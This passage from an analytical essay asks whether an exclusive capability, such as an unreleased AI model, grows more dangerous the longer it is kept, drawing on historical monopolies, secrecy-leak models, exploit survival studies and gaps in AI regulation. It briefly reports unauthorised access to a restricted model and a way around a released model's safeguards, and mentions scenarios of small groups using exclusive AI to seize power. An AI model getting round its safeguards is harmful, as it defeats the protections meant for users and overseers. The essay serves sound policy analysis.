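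If a lead becomes less dangerous as it decays, attempts to seize or steal the capability should be most common soon after it appears and become rarer as rivals match it. Most old leads should end without conflict, when a competitor launches an equivalent or the holder loses interest. Researchers can test this with records of how long states kept technologies exclusive and how often people rediscover secret exploits. A lead that stayed valuable for years while others were trying to match it would count against the argument.

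If the danger shrinks because defenders use the time to protect themselves, a capability should do less harm on release when they had access to it beforehand, and extra months should help them less once they have installed the repairs. Delay without access should bring no such benefit. One way to test this would be to compare Firefox with an equally exposed program whose maintainers never saw Mythos's findings. If attackers with similar models later did just as much damage to both, Glasswing's head start would have made little difference.

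The two arguments also imply different changes in monthly risk. As the lead decays, the risk of seizure falls, but the risk of ordinary cyberattacks may rise because the rivals that catch up eventually include criminals and hostile states. Protection reduces the damage from those attacks, but not the incentive to seize the next model.

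## The view that duration is not the cause

The two views described so far both hold that time itself affects how dangerous a lead is. On a third view, knowing a lead's age doesn't help anyone judge its danger if they already know how large it is, how fast it is growing, who knows about it, and whether anyone can hold its owner to account. Time seems to matter only because these things often change as it passes. If so, one lead can be much more dangerous than another of the same age.

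### Size and growth

The size of a lead determines how much a thief or a government would gain by taking it. Mythos Preview gave Anthropic a small lead in some hacking tasks and a large lead in others, and both leads were the same age. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos on the UK AI Security Institute's hacking tasks but remained far behind at attacking browser software. Someone who already had GPT-5.5 would have gained almost nothing by stealing Mythos for tasks like the institute's, but a great deal by stealing it to attack browsers.

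That comparison measures the temptation, not the number of attempts, but at least one attempt came early. *Too Dangerous to Deploy*, a spring 2026 essay in Just Security, reports that a group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors within weeks of the model's announcement.

The growth of a lead matters separately from its size because rivals act on what they expect. A rival may prefer to act now if it expects the gap to widen, whereas it can wait if the gap is fixed. This idea is central to the bargaining model of war. GPT-4 was too weak to widen OpenAI's lead much during the six months before its release. If another company also held a model for six months but used it for research, it might get the ninefold yearly efficiency gain that Stix and colleagues imagined. If its rivals stayed at threefold, it would have gained a 1.7-fold efficiency advantage over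 them by the end of the six months (√9 ÷ √3).

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe internal use as "upstream" of the products a company sells, because it determines what the company can release later and how soon. They cite a 2025 remark by Dario Amodei that AI was generating about 90% of Anthropic's internal code. But a company could keep the same model private for just as long without using it to build anything, and its lead would not grow.

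### Who knows about the lead

A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it. A method of tracking submarines may not, because the enemy can make its submarines quieter. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, asked when a state would tell a rival about a capability that exposure could ruin. Telling the rival can deter or coerce it, but also gives it the chance to find a counter. Most earlier scholarship, according to *Conceal or Reveal?*, held that states have little reason to speak up. Green and Long argue that the choice depends on whether the holder has other ways to do the same job and on how well the rival could respond:

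| | Rival could counter it easily | Rival would struggle to counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Holder has no substitute | Conceal | Could go either way |
| Holder has substitutes | Could go either way | Reveal |

Green and Long's earlier essay *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017) gives an example of each extreme from the early 1980s. East German intelligence sources alleged that the United States had a programme, CANOPY WING, to disrupt Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. CANOPY WING would have been invaluable in a war and fairly easy to block, so the United States kept quiet about it. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defence conversations. It had other sources of intelligence, the Soviets would have found it expensive to change their procedures, and the recordings exposed their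 lies about the attack.

The argument applies mainly to long peacetime rivalries. In a major war, a state would use the capability. Long explained on a podcast from the journal International Security (2021) that in a crisis, the rival might back down, repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later.

The United States became more open about tracking Soviet submarines as the Soviet ability to respond changed. In the 1960s it had few other ways to get such good warning of a major war, and it expected the Soviets to make their submarines harder to track if they learned of the tracking. It kept the tracking secret until the spy John Walker and his associates in the US Navy revealed it. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines nearer home, where they could protect them. By the 1980s the United States had recovered some of its tracking ability and believed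 that the Soviets would have great difficulty building quieter submarines. American admirals began to discuss the tracking openly in Congress.

On this view, a concealed lead provokes no one until someone discovers it, so the danger from rivals begins at that point, whether the lead is one year old or ten.

American codebreaking in the 1940s fits this pattern. *William Weisband* (Gonzalez, 2020) recounts that US Army codebreakers discovered in 1943 that the Soviets were reusing cipher keys meant to be used only once. By the late 1940s, the codebreakers could follow Soviet military logistics. Soviet countermeasures ended this access over several months in 1948, after William Weisband, a Soviet agent working as a linguist at the codebreakers' headquarters, revealed the secret.

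Between August 1945 and 1948 the United States also had the atomic bomb, which everyone knew about. The Soviet Union worked urgently to build its own bomb but did nothing about the codebreaking lead, which was two years older. The two capabilities differ in much more than publicity, so it is fairer to compare the codebreaking lead just before and just after the Soviets found out about it. The Soviet response changed completely, although the lead was barely older.

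Gonzalez argues that if the intercepts had still been working, the Americans would most likely have noticed the Soviet supplies going to North Korea before it invaded the South in June 1950, and might have found a way to avoid the war. The first claim is easier to accept than the second, since officials can see a build-up and still misjudge what it means.

Rivals may know about a lead that is hidden from the public. In 1946, American codebreakers read a 1944 Soviet message that named scientists working on the atomic bomb, which showed that Soviet intelligence had known about the project well before Hiroshima. A concealed lead can also be dangerous without provoking anyone, because the holder may use it to seize power. Forethought describes scenarios in which a small group has exclusive access to AI, and such a group would find it easier to seize power if nobody outside it knew what it had.

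In *Article Review 145* (2020), the naval strategist Holmes objects that states don't face a simple choice between concealing and revealing. They can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. Green and Long describe the United States doing this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, when it apparently fed Soviet spies misleading technical details. In 1988 the CIA found no evidence of a Soviet system for countering stealth. This partial disclosure helps deterrence if the rival gives up. Otherwise, the rival knows enough to feel threatened but not enough to defend itself.

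### Whether anyone can hold the owner to account

An owner is accountable if outsiders can find out what it is doing with the capability and make it stop. *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, an April 2026 essay in Just Security, argues that nobody could do this with Mythos. Anthropic alone decided to restrict the model. No regulator could have required the restriction, and no government could have stopped the company from releasing the model to everyone. The essay approves of Anthropic's choice but warns that "relief is not the same as security", since the next company might choose differently.

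*Too Dangerous to Deploy* makes a similar complaint, calling Project Glasswing a promising start that relies too heavily on companies' own judgment. It adds that European governments were asking why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. Both essays appeared within weeks of the announcement, and their objection was as strong then as it would have been after five years.

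Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) discusses risks from governments as well as companies. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Three days later, after Amazon told officials about a way around those safeguards, the White House imposed export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw both models. This showed that a government could stop the company, but the administration had recently clashed with Anthropic over military use of its models, and the essay says officials could use safety measures to punish companies that defy them. It accepts that restricting Mythos temporarily may have been right, but warns that permanent restrictions would leave control of AI with a few companies and agencies.

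Fable 5 also shows how outsiders can correct a company once they can see its product, a check that is missing while a model has no outside users. At first, if Anthropic suspected that someone was using Fable 5's answers to train a rival model, it switched them to a weaker model without telling them. AI researchers protested, and on June 11 Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible.

Other industries don't leave disclosure to the company. Kwon and Casper point out that American drug companies must send regulators their trial plans and results before and during testing, and that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. If a drug company tested an unapproved medicine for two years while an AI company used an unreleased model for just as long, regulators would know far more about the medicine than about the model.

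### What the rules miss

Kwon and Casper examined the EU's AI Act and its code of practice, state laws in California and New York, and a bill in the US Senate. They found three gaps, which they trace to rules designed for products that a company develops first and sells afterwards:

1. **Scope.** It is often unclear whether the rules cover internal use at all. California and New York require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. The Senate bill bans "deployment" by companies that don't comply, but defines deployment as giving access to someone outside.
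2. **Timing.** Regulators assess a model at fixed points, while a company can change an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a model that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company judges each change to be minor, it need not make a new disclosure.
3. **Information.** Regulators can't easily tell which internal models exist. Under the Senate bill they could demand a model's code and weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, but they would first need to know which company to ask. California and New York receive confidential summaries every quarter, without the underlying test data.

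The scope gap is narrower in Europe than this might suggest. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the AI Act applies to internal models because companies build them into working systems before using them. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the European Commission's guidelines also cover a model used in internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others. A company could still dispute whether research on its next model counts as such a process.

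Some of the enforcement gaps have narrowed since January 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the EU's AI Office gained investigation and enforcement powers in August. It also reports that Illinois passed a law in July that will require annual independent audits from 2028 and give auditors access to unredacted documents. But the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* that passed its first chamber let the developer describe how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new disclosure, which leaves the timing gap open.

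American law still imposes no general duty to report an alarming discovery. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found that a company may have no clear obligation to tell the public about dangerous behaviour in testing if the behaviour has not caused a data breach, harmed consumers or affected investors. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend California's approach, in which companies must disclose their practices and the state checks their claims, but say that it will need to respond to AI that fully automates AI research.

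Two proposals address that problem. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reports one from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, say companies should report each internal model's capabilities, uses and safety measures, and who oversees it.

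*The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* proposes letting regulators pause the release of a dangerous model. This power would apply only when a company wanted to make the model widely available, so it would not affect a model the company kept for itself. It could even give a company another reason not to release a model.

### Duration as a warning sign

People who think the danger grows over time can reasonably reply that if leads usually become larger, grow faster and become known to more people as they age, duration is a usable warning sign even if it doesn't cause the danger. Outsiders may be unable to measure a company's lead or count the people who know about it, but they can tell how much time has passed. A fixed waiting period like the one Amodei proposed would also be easier to enforce than a rule about the size of the lead.

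Duration is an imperfect sign of instability, because the underlying variables don't always rise together. GPT-5.5 reduced Anthropic's lead within a month. Accountability may improve with time, since a model that a company keeps private from 2026 to 2028 would come under Illinois's audits only at the end of that period. The starting date can also be unclear. Kwon and Casper note that an internal model may pass gradually from experiment to everyday use, with no moment that counts as deployment. A company could also restart the count by giving an updated model a new name.

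A stronger form of the reply is that duration can be a cause by letting more people learn the secret. If staff turnover keeps spreading it, waiting raises the risk of a leak. A study that compared only leads known to equal numbers of people would find that age made no difference. That finding would be correct about how the danger arises, but a holder would be wrong to conclude that waiting was harmless. The argument applies much less to growth, because a company can stop using a model for research while it waits.

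### Telling a sign from a cause

Simply plotting monthly risk against age won't settle the dispute. Imagine many concealed leads that carry no risk until a rival discovers them. Each month begins with a 3% chance of discovery, and from that month on the lead has a constant 5% monthly risk of ending badly:

| Month | Share of surviving leads that rivals know about | Average monthly risk |
|---|---|---|
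| 1 | 3% | 0.15% |
| 12 | 25% | 1.2% |
| 24 | 37% | 1.9% |

The average monthly risk rises more than twelvefold in two years, although a lead's age has no effect on its risk before or after discovery. The average can also fall while each lead's risk stays constant. If half of all leads are large, with a monthly risk of 4%, and half are small, with a monthly risk of 1%, the average starts at 2.5%. By month 24 it has fallen to 2.0%, because more of the large leads have already ended badly.

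Political scientists face the same problem when they study how long wars or governments last. *Parametric models, duration dependence, and time-varying data revisited* warns that an apparent effect of duration can emerge or disappear when researchers add or remove variables that change over time. In *Reply to "Time is Not A Theoretical Variable"*, Carter and Signorino (2010) nevertheless agree with their critic Neal Beck that a graph of the hazard can be informative. The graph can show researchers when the risk changes, and so where to look for a cause.

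A better test would compare leads of different ages that match in size, growth, publicity and accountability. If the older ones were still more likely to end badly in a given month, duration would matter in some way that the four variables don't capture. Researchers could also check whether a lead's risk jumps when a spy exposes it or falls when inspectors arrive. If it does, and the change is similar for young and old leads, that favours the third view. To find out whether waiting causes exposure, they would need to check whether older secrets are more likely to leak in a given month.

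The submarine and codebreaking cases favour the third view, but historians know about them partly because spies exposed them. Secrets that became obsolete while still undiscovered are much harder to find, so concealed leads probably end in a shock less often than the surviving records suggest.

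## How long exclusive technologies have stayed exclusive

Historical monopolies on a technology have lasted anywhere from two years to more than four centuries:

| Holder and capability | What outsiders knew | How long the lead lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine Empire: Greek fire, a naval incendiary weapon | That it existed, but not how it worked | More than 400 years, from about 672 | The empire lost the method |
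| Britain: cotton-spinning machinery | That it existed, but exporting it was illegal | 16 years, 1774–1790 | A mill worker emigrated with the design in his memory |
| US Army: reading Soviet ciphers | Nothing | 5 years, 1943–1948 | A spy told the Soviets |
| United States: atomic bomb | That it existed | 4 years, 1945–1949 | The Soviet Union built its own |
| GCHQ, a British intelligence agency: public-key cryptography | Nothing | 2 to 6 years, ending in 1976–1977 | Academics discovered it independently |
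| IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA): differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers | Nothing | 16 years, 1974–1990 | Academics discovered it independently |

Some of these dates are debatable. The British figure runs from a 1774 export ban to the first lasting American spinning mill, but France was acquiring British machinery throughout the century, and Britain didn't repeal its ban until 1843. The GCHQ figure ends when outsiders published the same ideas, although the agency kept its own discovery secret for another 20 years.

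### Greek fire

Byzantine ships sprayed Greek fire at enemy vessels through a metal tube called a siphōn. The liquid stuck to whatever it hit and kept burning on water. Most modern scholars think it contained petroleum, like napalm. The chronicler Theophanes credits it to Kallinikos, a skilled worker who fled Syria and reached the Byzantines around 672, when Arab forces were threatening Constantinople.

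*Secrecy, technology, and war*, by the historian Alex Roland (2017), follows Greek fire from 678 to 1204. Roland attributes its long exclusivity to its being a system, made up of the liquid, the equipment that heated and pressurised it, the siphōn, the ships and the trained crews. Each technician or operator knew about only one component, so no captive could explain the rest.

This arrangement survived several losses. In 814 the Bulgarians took two Byzantine towns and captured 36 siphōns and some of the liquid, but couldn't use them. In 827 the Arabs captured a fireship intact. They had their own incendiary liquids, which they threw in grenades or from catapults, but they never reproduced the siphōn. The emperor Constantine VII wrote that an official once took a bribe to hand some of the liquid to an enemy. He also passed on a commandment, quoted by HistoryNet, urging the faithful to kill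 anyone who tried to give the secret away, even an emperor or a patriarch.

Leaks and thefts therefore don't always spread a technology, because a rival may get part of a capability without being able to use it. A stolen AI model would be easier to use than a captured siphōn, because the file contains everything the model has learned. The thief would still need suitable chips to run it.

Exclusive access to Greek fire also helped the empire's rulers stay in power against internal rivals. The imperial fleet at Constantinople used it to defeat rebel fleets in 727, about 55 years after the weapon appeared, and again during the revolt of Thomas the Slav in 821–823, about 150 years after it appeared.

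An article from Southern Cross University dates the loss of the recipe to the fall of the empire in 1453, but the weapon may have gone out of use much earlier. The Byzantine princess Anna Komnene described its use against a fleet from Pisa in 1099, and writers still mentioned it in the twelfth century. No account confirms that the defenders used it when the Fourth Crusade attacked Constantinople in 1203. By then the empire had neglected its armed forces for two decades, and it may also have lost access to the ingredients or forgotten the method. Dividing up the knowledge had made it hard to steal but probably also increased the risk of losing it, since the weapon would fail if the people who understood one component died without successors. The crusaders captured the city in 1204, but given the neglect of the armed forces, the loss of one weapon probably explains little of that defeat.

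In the nineteenth century, an Armenian named Kavafian offered the Ottoman government a new form of Greek fire, but refused to reveal its composition and demanded command of its use at sea. The authorities reportedly poisoned him soon afterwards without learning the secret. If the story is true, the danger came from his bargaining position, which was most provocative on the day he made the offer.

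### British textile machinery

Europeans knew that Britain had better textile machines, so Parliament tried to keep the machines and the people who understood them at home. Jeremy's *Damming the Flood* (1977) lists six such textile statutes between 1695 and 1782. Later laws covered metalworking, paper-making, glass, pottery and leather equipment, and a 1799 act made it illegal to entice coal miners abroad.

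Foreign governments recruited the workers anyway. For several decades the French government employed John Holker, a Catholic from near Manchester who supported the exiled Stuart kings. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how he collected samples of tools and products and persuaded experienced English workmen to move to France. Parliament responded with more bans, but *Industrial Espionage and Technology Transfer* reports that France continued to obtain British workers, machinery and production methods.

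Samuel Slater, the best-known emigrant, had risen from apprentice to overseer in an English mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning system. According to the National Park Service's *Early American Manufacturing*, he memorised the details of Arkwright's water frame and sailed to America in 1789 posing as a farmer. The merchant Moses Brown had been trying to start a mill in Rhode Island, but the National Park Service's *Samuel Slater* notes that all his attempts had failed. That December Slater wrote to offer his services, citing his experience with Arkwright's works in a letter that Housman quotes in *Slater Mill and Rhode Island System*. A year later the first permanent American cotton-spinning mill was running in Pawtucket, with nine children as its workforce.

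Searching a trunk could not reveal what Slater had memorized. English customs officers relied partly on oaths, which emigrants could break. Jeremy cites an 1817 letter from Samuel Mearbeck, who told customs officers in Boston how he had got out of England with his cutlery tools. They asked whether he had sworn a false oath. He answered with a line of satirical verse saying, in effect, that the blame for an oath lies with whoever imposes it. The officers laughed and asked him to repeat it so they could write it down.

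*Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's research, reports that exporters also smuggled machinery out through major ports and could buy insurance against discovery. It also describes how the most important knowledge moved over time from individual artisans to small specialised teams and then into machine tools, while British policy kept focusing on people.

The restrictions could also encourage the competition they were meant to prevent. In an 1826 debate recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of Machinery*, the member of Parliament Pascoe Grenfell recalled that after Britain stopped sending copper sheathing for ships to France, the French set up their own factories, and the one at Rouen became a formidable rival. Another member, Joseph Hume, presented a petition from Manchester machine-makers who could not legally fill foreign orders worth £20,000. Foreigners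 in the city were hiring English workers to build the machines abroad instead.

Parliament lifted the ban on workers' emigration in 1824. In 1825 a committee recommended ending the ban on machinery exports too, but the government kept it and granted more and more exceptions. In 1843, Lord Dalhousie told the House of Lords that most machines on the banned list could leave with Treasury permission and that smugglers shipped the rest in pieces. According to Hansard, he added that Belgium was selling machinery to Britain's own colonies even though its machines were more expensive and worse. Lord Stanhope objected that Britain was giving away an advantage it ought to keep, but the bill to lift the ban passed that evening.

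This case gives the strong claim some support, because Jeremy concludes that the restrictions became harder to enforce over time. The technology became more likely to spread as rivals built their own industries and machines replaced craft knowledge. But each new leak also mattered less, because buyers could increasingly get machines elsewhere. The repeal that Stanhope feared mostly legalised an existing trade.

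### Public-key cryptography

With an ordinary cipher, two people must share a secret key before they can exchange messages. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement. The receiver publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and keeps a second key that decrypts it. Much of the internet's security now depends on this idea.

James Ellis of GCHQ showed in 1970 that public-key encryption was possible. Schneier on Security's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* calls his scheme "thoroughly impractical", but his colleagues improved on it. In 1973 Clifford Cocks wrote a classified paper describing essentially what is now called RSA, and in 1974 Malcolm Williamson invented a method closely related to the Diffie–Hellman key exchange.

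Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published their own work in 1976, and the inventors of RSA followed in 1977. Diffie and Hellman did not know about the British research, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

When Diffie and Hellman published, Ellis's idea was six years old and Williamson's algorithm was two. Both lost their exclusivity at the same time because academic researchers had taken up the subject. The two discoveries are too closely related to count as separate tests, but they illustrate how a lead can end for reasons that have little to do with how long it has lasted.

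GCHQ kept its work on public key cryptography secret until December 1997, when it began publishing six papers written between 1970 and 1987. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reported that Diffie accepted the British claim of parallel invention. The Aperiodical's *GCHQ has declassified James Ellis's papers on public key cryptography* describes the 2016 release of two of Ellis's original papers from 1970.

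For its last 20 years, then, the secret was still concealed but no longer exclusive. Its disclosure changed who got credit for the invention, but it gave nobody a new capability. Measured by the date of disclosure, the lead lasted 27 years, but its practical advantage lasted six at most.

### Differential cryptanalysis

Differential cryptanalysis is a way to find a cipher's key. The attacker picks pairs of messages that differ in a particular way, has each pair encrypted, and compares the results. If some differences in the output appear more often than they would by chance, they reveal information about the key.

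IBM designed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and the US government adopted it in 1977. IBM's researchers already knew about differential cryptanalysis. According to an encyclopedia article in the SolarSPELL digital library, which cites the journalist Steven Levy, the NSA asked them to keep it secret. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, later explained that the technique worked against many ciphers and that publishing it might have harmed national security.

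The team used its knowledge to strengthen DES. A central part of the cipher is a set of tables, called S-boxes, that replace small groups of bits with others. IBM chose tables that would resist the attack but did not explain why, which led some outsiders to suspect a hidden weakness.

Biham and Shamir (1990) publicly announced the same technique in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*. DES scrambles each block of a message in 16 rounds. Their attack could break an eight-round version within minutes on a personal computer, and versions with up to 15 rounds faster than trying all 2⁵⁶ keys. The full cipher was much harder to break. Coppersmith calculated in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that an attacker would need more than a thousand terabytes of chosen messages. Shortly before Biham and Shamir gave a full account of their method in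 *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, Coppersmith revealed that IBM's team had known of it since 1974.

Publication ended a 16-year lead and calmed suspicion about DES, because the S-boxes turned out to be much stronger against the attack than random ones would have been. DES users had unknowingly benefited from the secret.

Designers of other ciphers had no such protection. Biham and Shamir developed the first version of their attack in response to FEAL, a cipher by Shoji Miyaguchi. FEAL's designers could not have known to defend against the technique unless they had found it themselves. This fits the worry that outsiders prepare for the wrong threats while a lead is concealed. The accumulated harm depends on how many messages the NSA or others read with the technique during those years, and the published history does not establish that number.

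### How quickly companies learn each other's secrets

Ordinary industrial secrets don't last as long as these famous ones. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield reported, using data from 100 American firms, that rivals learned of a company's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, on average. Details of how it worked generally leaked out within about a year.

Companies can learn how something works well before they make use of it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to estimate how long ideas take to spread through the American economy. The most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. These delays include the time a company needs to take an interest in an idea and build on it, so they don't contradict Mansfield's shorter ones.

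Neither set of averages shows whether the monthly risk of a leak rises as a secret ages. A secret with a constant 8.3% monthly chance of leaking will last 12 months on average, and so will one that is safe for 11 months and certain to leak in the twelfth. To tell them apart, a researcher would need to know how many secrets leaked at each age and how many were still secret.

### A model of leaks

The physicist David Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, built a model of how long a group can keep a secret. Any insider can expose it, deliberately or by accident. If p is the chance that one insider does so in a year, and N is the number of insiders, the yearly risk is

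φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

and the cumulative risk after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−φt)

With a fixed number of insiders, φ is the same every year, and only the cumulative risk grows.

Grimes estimated p from three scandals, assuming that each secret had at least a 50% chance of having come out by the time it did:

| Secret | Insiders assumed | Years before exposure | Yearly risk per insider |
|---|---|---|---|
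| The NSA's PRISM internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld treatment from men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| Unreliable forensic science at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

At the lowest of these rates, a group of 1,257 people has a yearly risk of 0.51%, which adds up to 5% over ten years and almost 10% over 20. To keep the cumulative risk below 5%, the group can have no more than 628 members for 20 years, or 125 for a century.

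The formula for L is correct only if the number of insiders stays constant. The original paper also used it for shrinking groups, inserting the current number of insiders as though the group had always been that small. For a group of 5,000 insiders that halves every ten years, with a risk of 5 in a million each, this gave a cumulative risk that peaked at 12% after 14 years and then fell. Cumulative risk cannot fall, because a secret that has come out cannot become secret again.

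In *Correction* (2016), Grimes replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk as it changes:

L = 1 − e^(−∫φ(t)dt), with the integral running from 0 to t

The corrected cumulative risk for the same group is 20% after 14 years and eventually levels off at about 30%. The yearly risk still falls, from 2.5% at the start to 0.6% after 20 years, because fewer people are left to talk.

The yearly risk of exposure rises if the group keeping the secret grows. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, applied the corrected model to imaginary cover-ups. One that involved a constant 52,765 public health staff would have a 50% chance of exposure after 171 weeks and a 75% chance after 342, so the chance that the secret survived would halve every 171 weeks. If a growing number of researchers joined the cover-up, the chance of exposure would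 reach 50% after 50 weeks and 75% only 21 weeks later.

In this model, a secret becomes more likely to leak as it ages only if more people learn it, as happens with staff turnover, or if each person who knows it becomes more likely to talk.

The correction leaves a smaller flaw. The model uses φ, a probability, as if it were a rate. Because φ cannot exceed 1, the model never gives more than a 63% chance of exposure within a year, however many people know. With a million insiders, and Grimes's lowest estimate of how likely each is to talk, the chance that at least one talks within a year would be 98%. The error hardly matters for groups of a few thousand.

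More importantly, the model leaves out discovery by outsiders, which ended the exclusivity of both cryptographic secrets. The three scandals also involved serious wrongdoing, so insiders had moral reasons to speak. Someone who knows how to build a better spinning machine may have no such reason, but can expect a rival to pay for the knowledge.

### The selection trap

Because Grimes used only secrets that had been exposed, his estimates of p may be too high. He acknowledges this, but thinks his generous counts of insiders more than compensate. A secret like GCHQ's, which ended with an official release, would not appear in such a sample.

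Old secrets can also look safer than young ones simply because the riskiest drop out first, and the effect is large when the risks differ widely. Imagine 1,000 secrets that begin on the same day. Half are leaky, with a constant 10% monthly risk of failure, and half are tight, with a constant 1% risk:

| Time | Leaky secrets left | Tight secrets left | Average risk in the next month |
|---|---|---|---|
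| Start | 500 | 500 | 5.5% |
| After 1 year | 141 | 443 | 3.2% |
| After 2 years | 40 | 393 | 1.8% |
| After 3 years | 11 | 348 | 1.3% |

The average monthly risk falls from 5.5% to 3.2% in a year, though no single secret has become safer. A leaky secret still carries a 10% risk every month after the first year, so its holder would be wrong to relax then because the average has fallen.

Someone who studied only the exposed secrets would make a different mistake, overestimating how hard secrets are to keep. After two years, 460 leaky secrets and 107 tight ones have come out. Their average monthly risk of exposure was 8.3%, compared with 5.5% for all 1,000.

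The famous cases are also biased towards long-lived leads. Greek fire became a legend partly because rivals failed to copy it for centuries, whereas few people remember a weapon that the enemy copied within a month. The durations of the six famous leads are therefore a poor guide to how long a new one will last. How they ended is more useful, particularly where there is a detailed record of what changed just before the end.

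### What ended the monopolies

Rivals or academics developed the capability for themselves in three of the six cases: the atomic bomb, public-key cryptography and differential cryptanalysis. Slater and the Soviet spy William Weisband ended exclusivity in two others by passing on what they knew. The Byzantines lost their capability. No outsider took any of the six by force, but governments already controlled most of them, so these cases are weak evidence of how often governments take capabilities from private owners. IBM, the only company among the holders, stayed silent at the NSA's request.

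The longest leads did not end in the largest shocks. Differential cryptanalysis became public after 16 years, and the most widely used civilian cipher already resisted it. Britain repealed its ban on machinery exports after more than a century, by a vote in a nearly empty chamber. British workers attacked power looms in British factories in the 1820s, but the violence had little to do with foreign access to the machines. By contrast, the codebreaking lead was five years old when the Soviets changed their ciphers, and its loss may have deprived the United States of warning of the Korean War.

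These differences have more to do with how suddenly others gained the capability, or learned to counter it, than with how long the lead had lasted. British machinery spread over decades through emigrants, smugglers and foreign factories, so repealing the export ban changed little. The American codebreakers, by contrast, lost most of their access within months.

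## How a secret software exploit gains and loses value

Software exploits are the best-measured secret advantage. Famous monopolies illustrate how a lead can end, but nobody can calculate a monthly risk from them because the secrets that never came out are missing from the record. The record for exploits is much more complete. An exploit attacks a particular flaw in a particular program, so its owner can note the day it found the flaw. Security researchers and software makers publish the flaws they discover, so the owner can check years later whether anyone else has found the same one. Researchers with access to the owner's records can count the secrets that lasted as well as those that failed.

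Exploits also have limits as evidence. A single exploit is a tiny lead compared with the atomic bomb, and when someone else finds the flaw, usually no harm follows because the software's maker repairs it. The data therefore help explain diffusion much more than seizure or co-option.

### How long exploits stayed secret

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report, studied 207 exploits that a private research group had built between 2002 and 2016. The group, which they call BUSBY, served as their stand-in for a government's hackers. By March 2016 its exploits had fared as follows:

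| What had happened to the flaw | Exploits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Still secret, in software that its maker maintained | 66 | 32% |
| Still secret, in software that its maker had abandoned | 13 | 6% |
| Others found it and the maker patched it | 69 | 33% |
| Others discussed it publicly without recognising the danger | 6 | 3% |
| The group itself made it public | 8 | 4% |
| Programmers removed it by chance while rewriting the code | 21 | 10% |
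| Uncertain | 24 | 12% |

Many of the exploits were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only the completed lifetimes would have underestimated how long exploits last. Ablon and Bogart used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. It counts an exploit still secret after eight years as having lasted at least eight years.

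For the 127 exploits that suited this method, they estimated a mean life of 6.9 years, with a margin of error of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter became known within 1.51 years and half within 5.07, while a quarter lasted more than 9.53. After finding a flaw, the group took a median of only 22 days to build a working exploit.

The spread also gives a rough test of the strong claim, that monthly risk rises with age. If a quarter of exploits become known in the first 1.51 years, the average risk over those 18 months is 1.6% a month. The same calculation works for the later stages:

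| Age of the exploit | Share still secret at the start | Share still secret at the end | Average monthly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1.51 years | 100% | 75% | 1.6% |
| 1.51 to 5.07 years | 75% | 50% | 0.9% |
| 5.07 to 9.53 years | 50% | 25% | 1.3% |

An exploit in its seventh year was about as likely to become known in the next month as a new one. Ablon and Bogart estimated the risk at each age more carefully and judged it "fairly constant over time" because it varied little compared with the margins of error. The higher risk at the start may arise because some flaws are easier to find, and other people find those first.

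If the risk is constant, an exploit that has survived five years will last another 6.9 years on average, the same as a new one. A thief would have as much reason to steal the old exploit as the new one. AI models are different because the best model in the world last year may be ordinary now.

Researchers who build exploits told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stopped working because programmers changed the code, and fewer because someone else found the flaw. None blamed a leak or a customer's use of the exploit, though sellers rarely know what their customers do.

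The group had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders. Seven of these became publicly known, after 1.4 years on average. That fits the idea that a secret is less safe when more people know it, but seven is a very small sample, and the average leaves out the two that never became known.

### Two ways to count rediscovery

The best-known figure from the RAND study is that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's flaws in a year. Ablon explained the calculation in a conference talk that shares the report's title, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*. At the end of each year, the researchers counted what share of the stockpile had become public, removed those exploits, and carried the rest forward with any new ones. The 5.7% is the median of the yearly shares. With checks every 90 days, the median would have been 0.87%. Over all 14 years together, the share was 40%.

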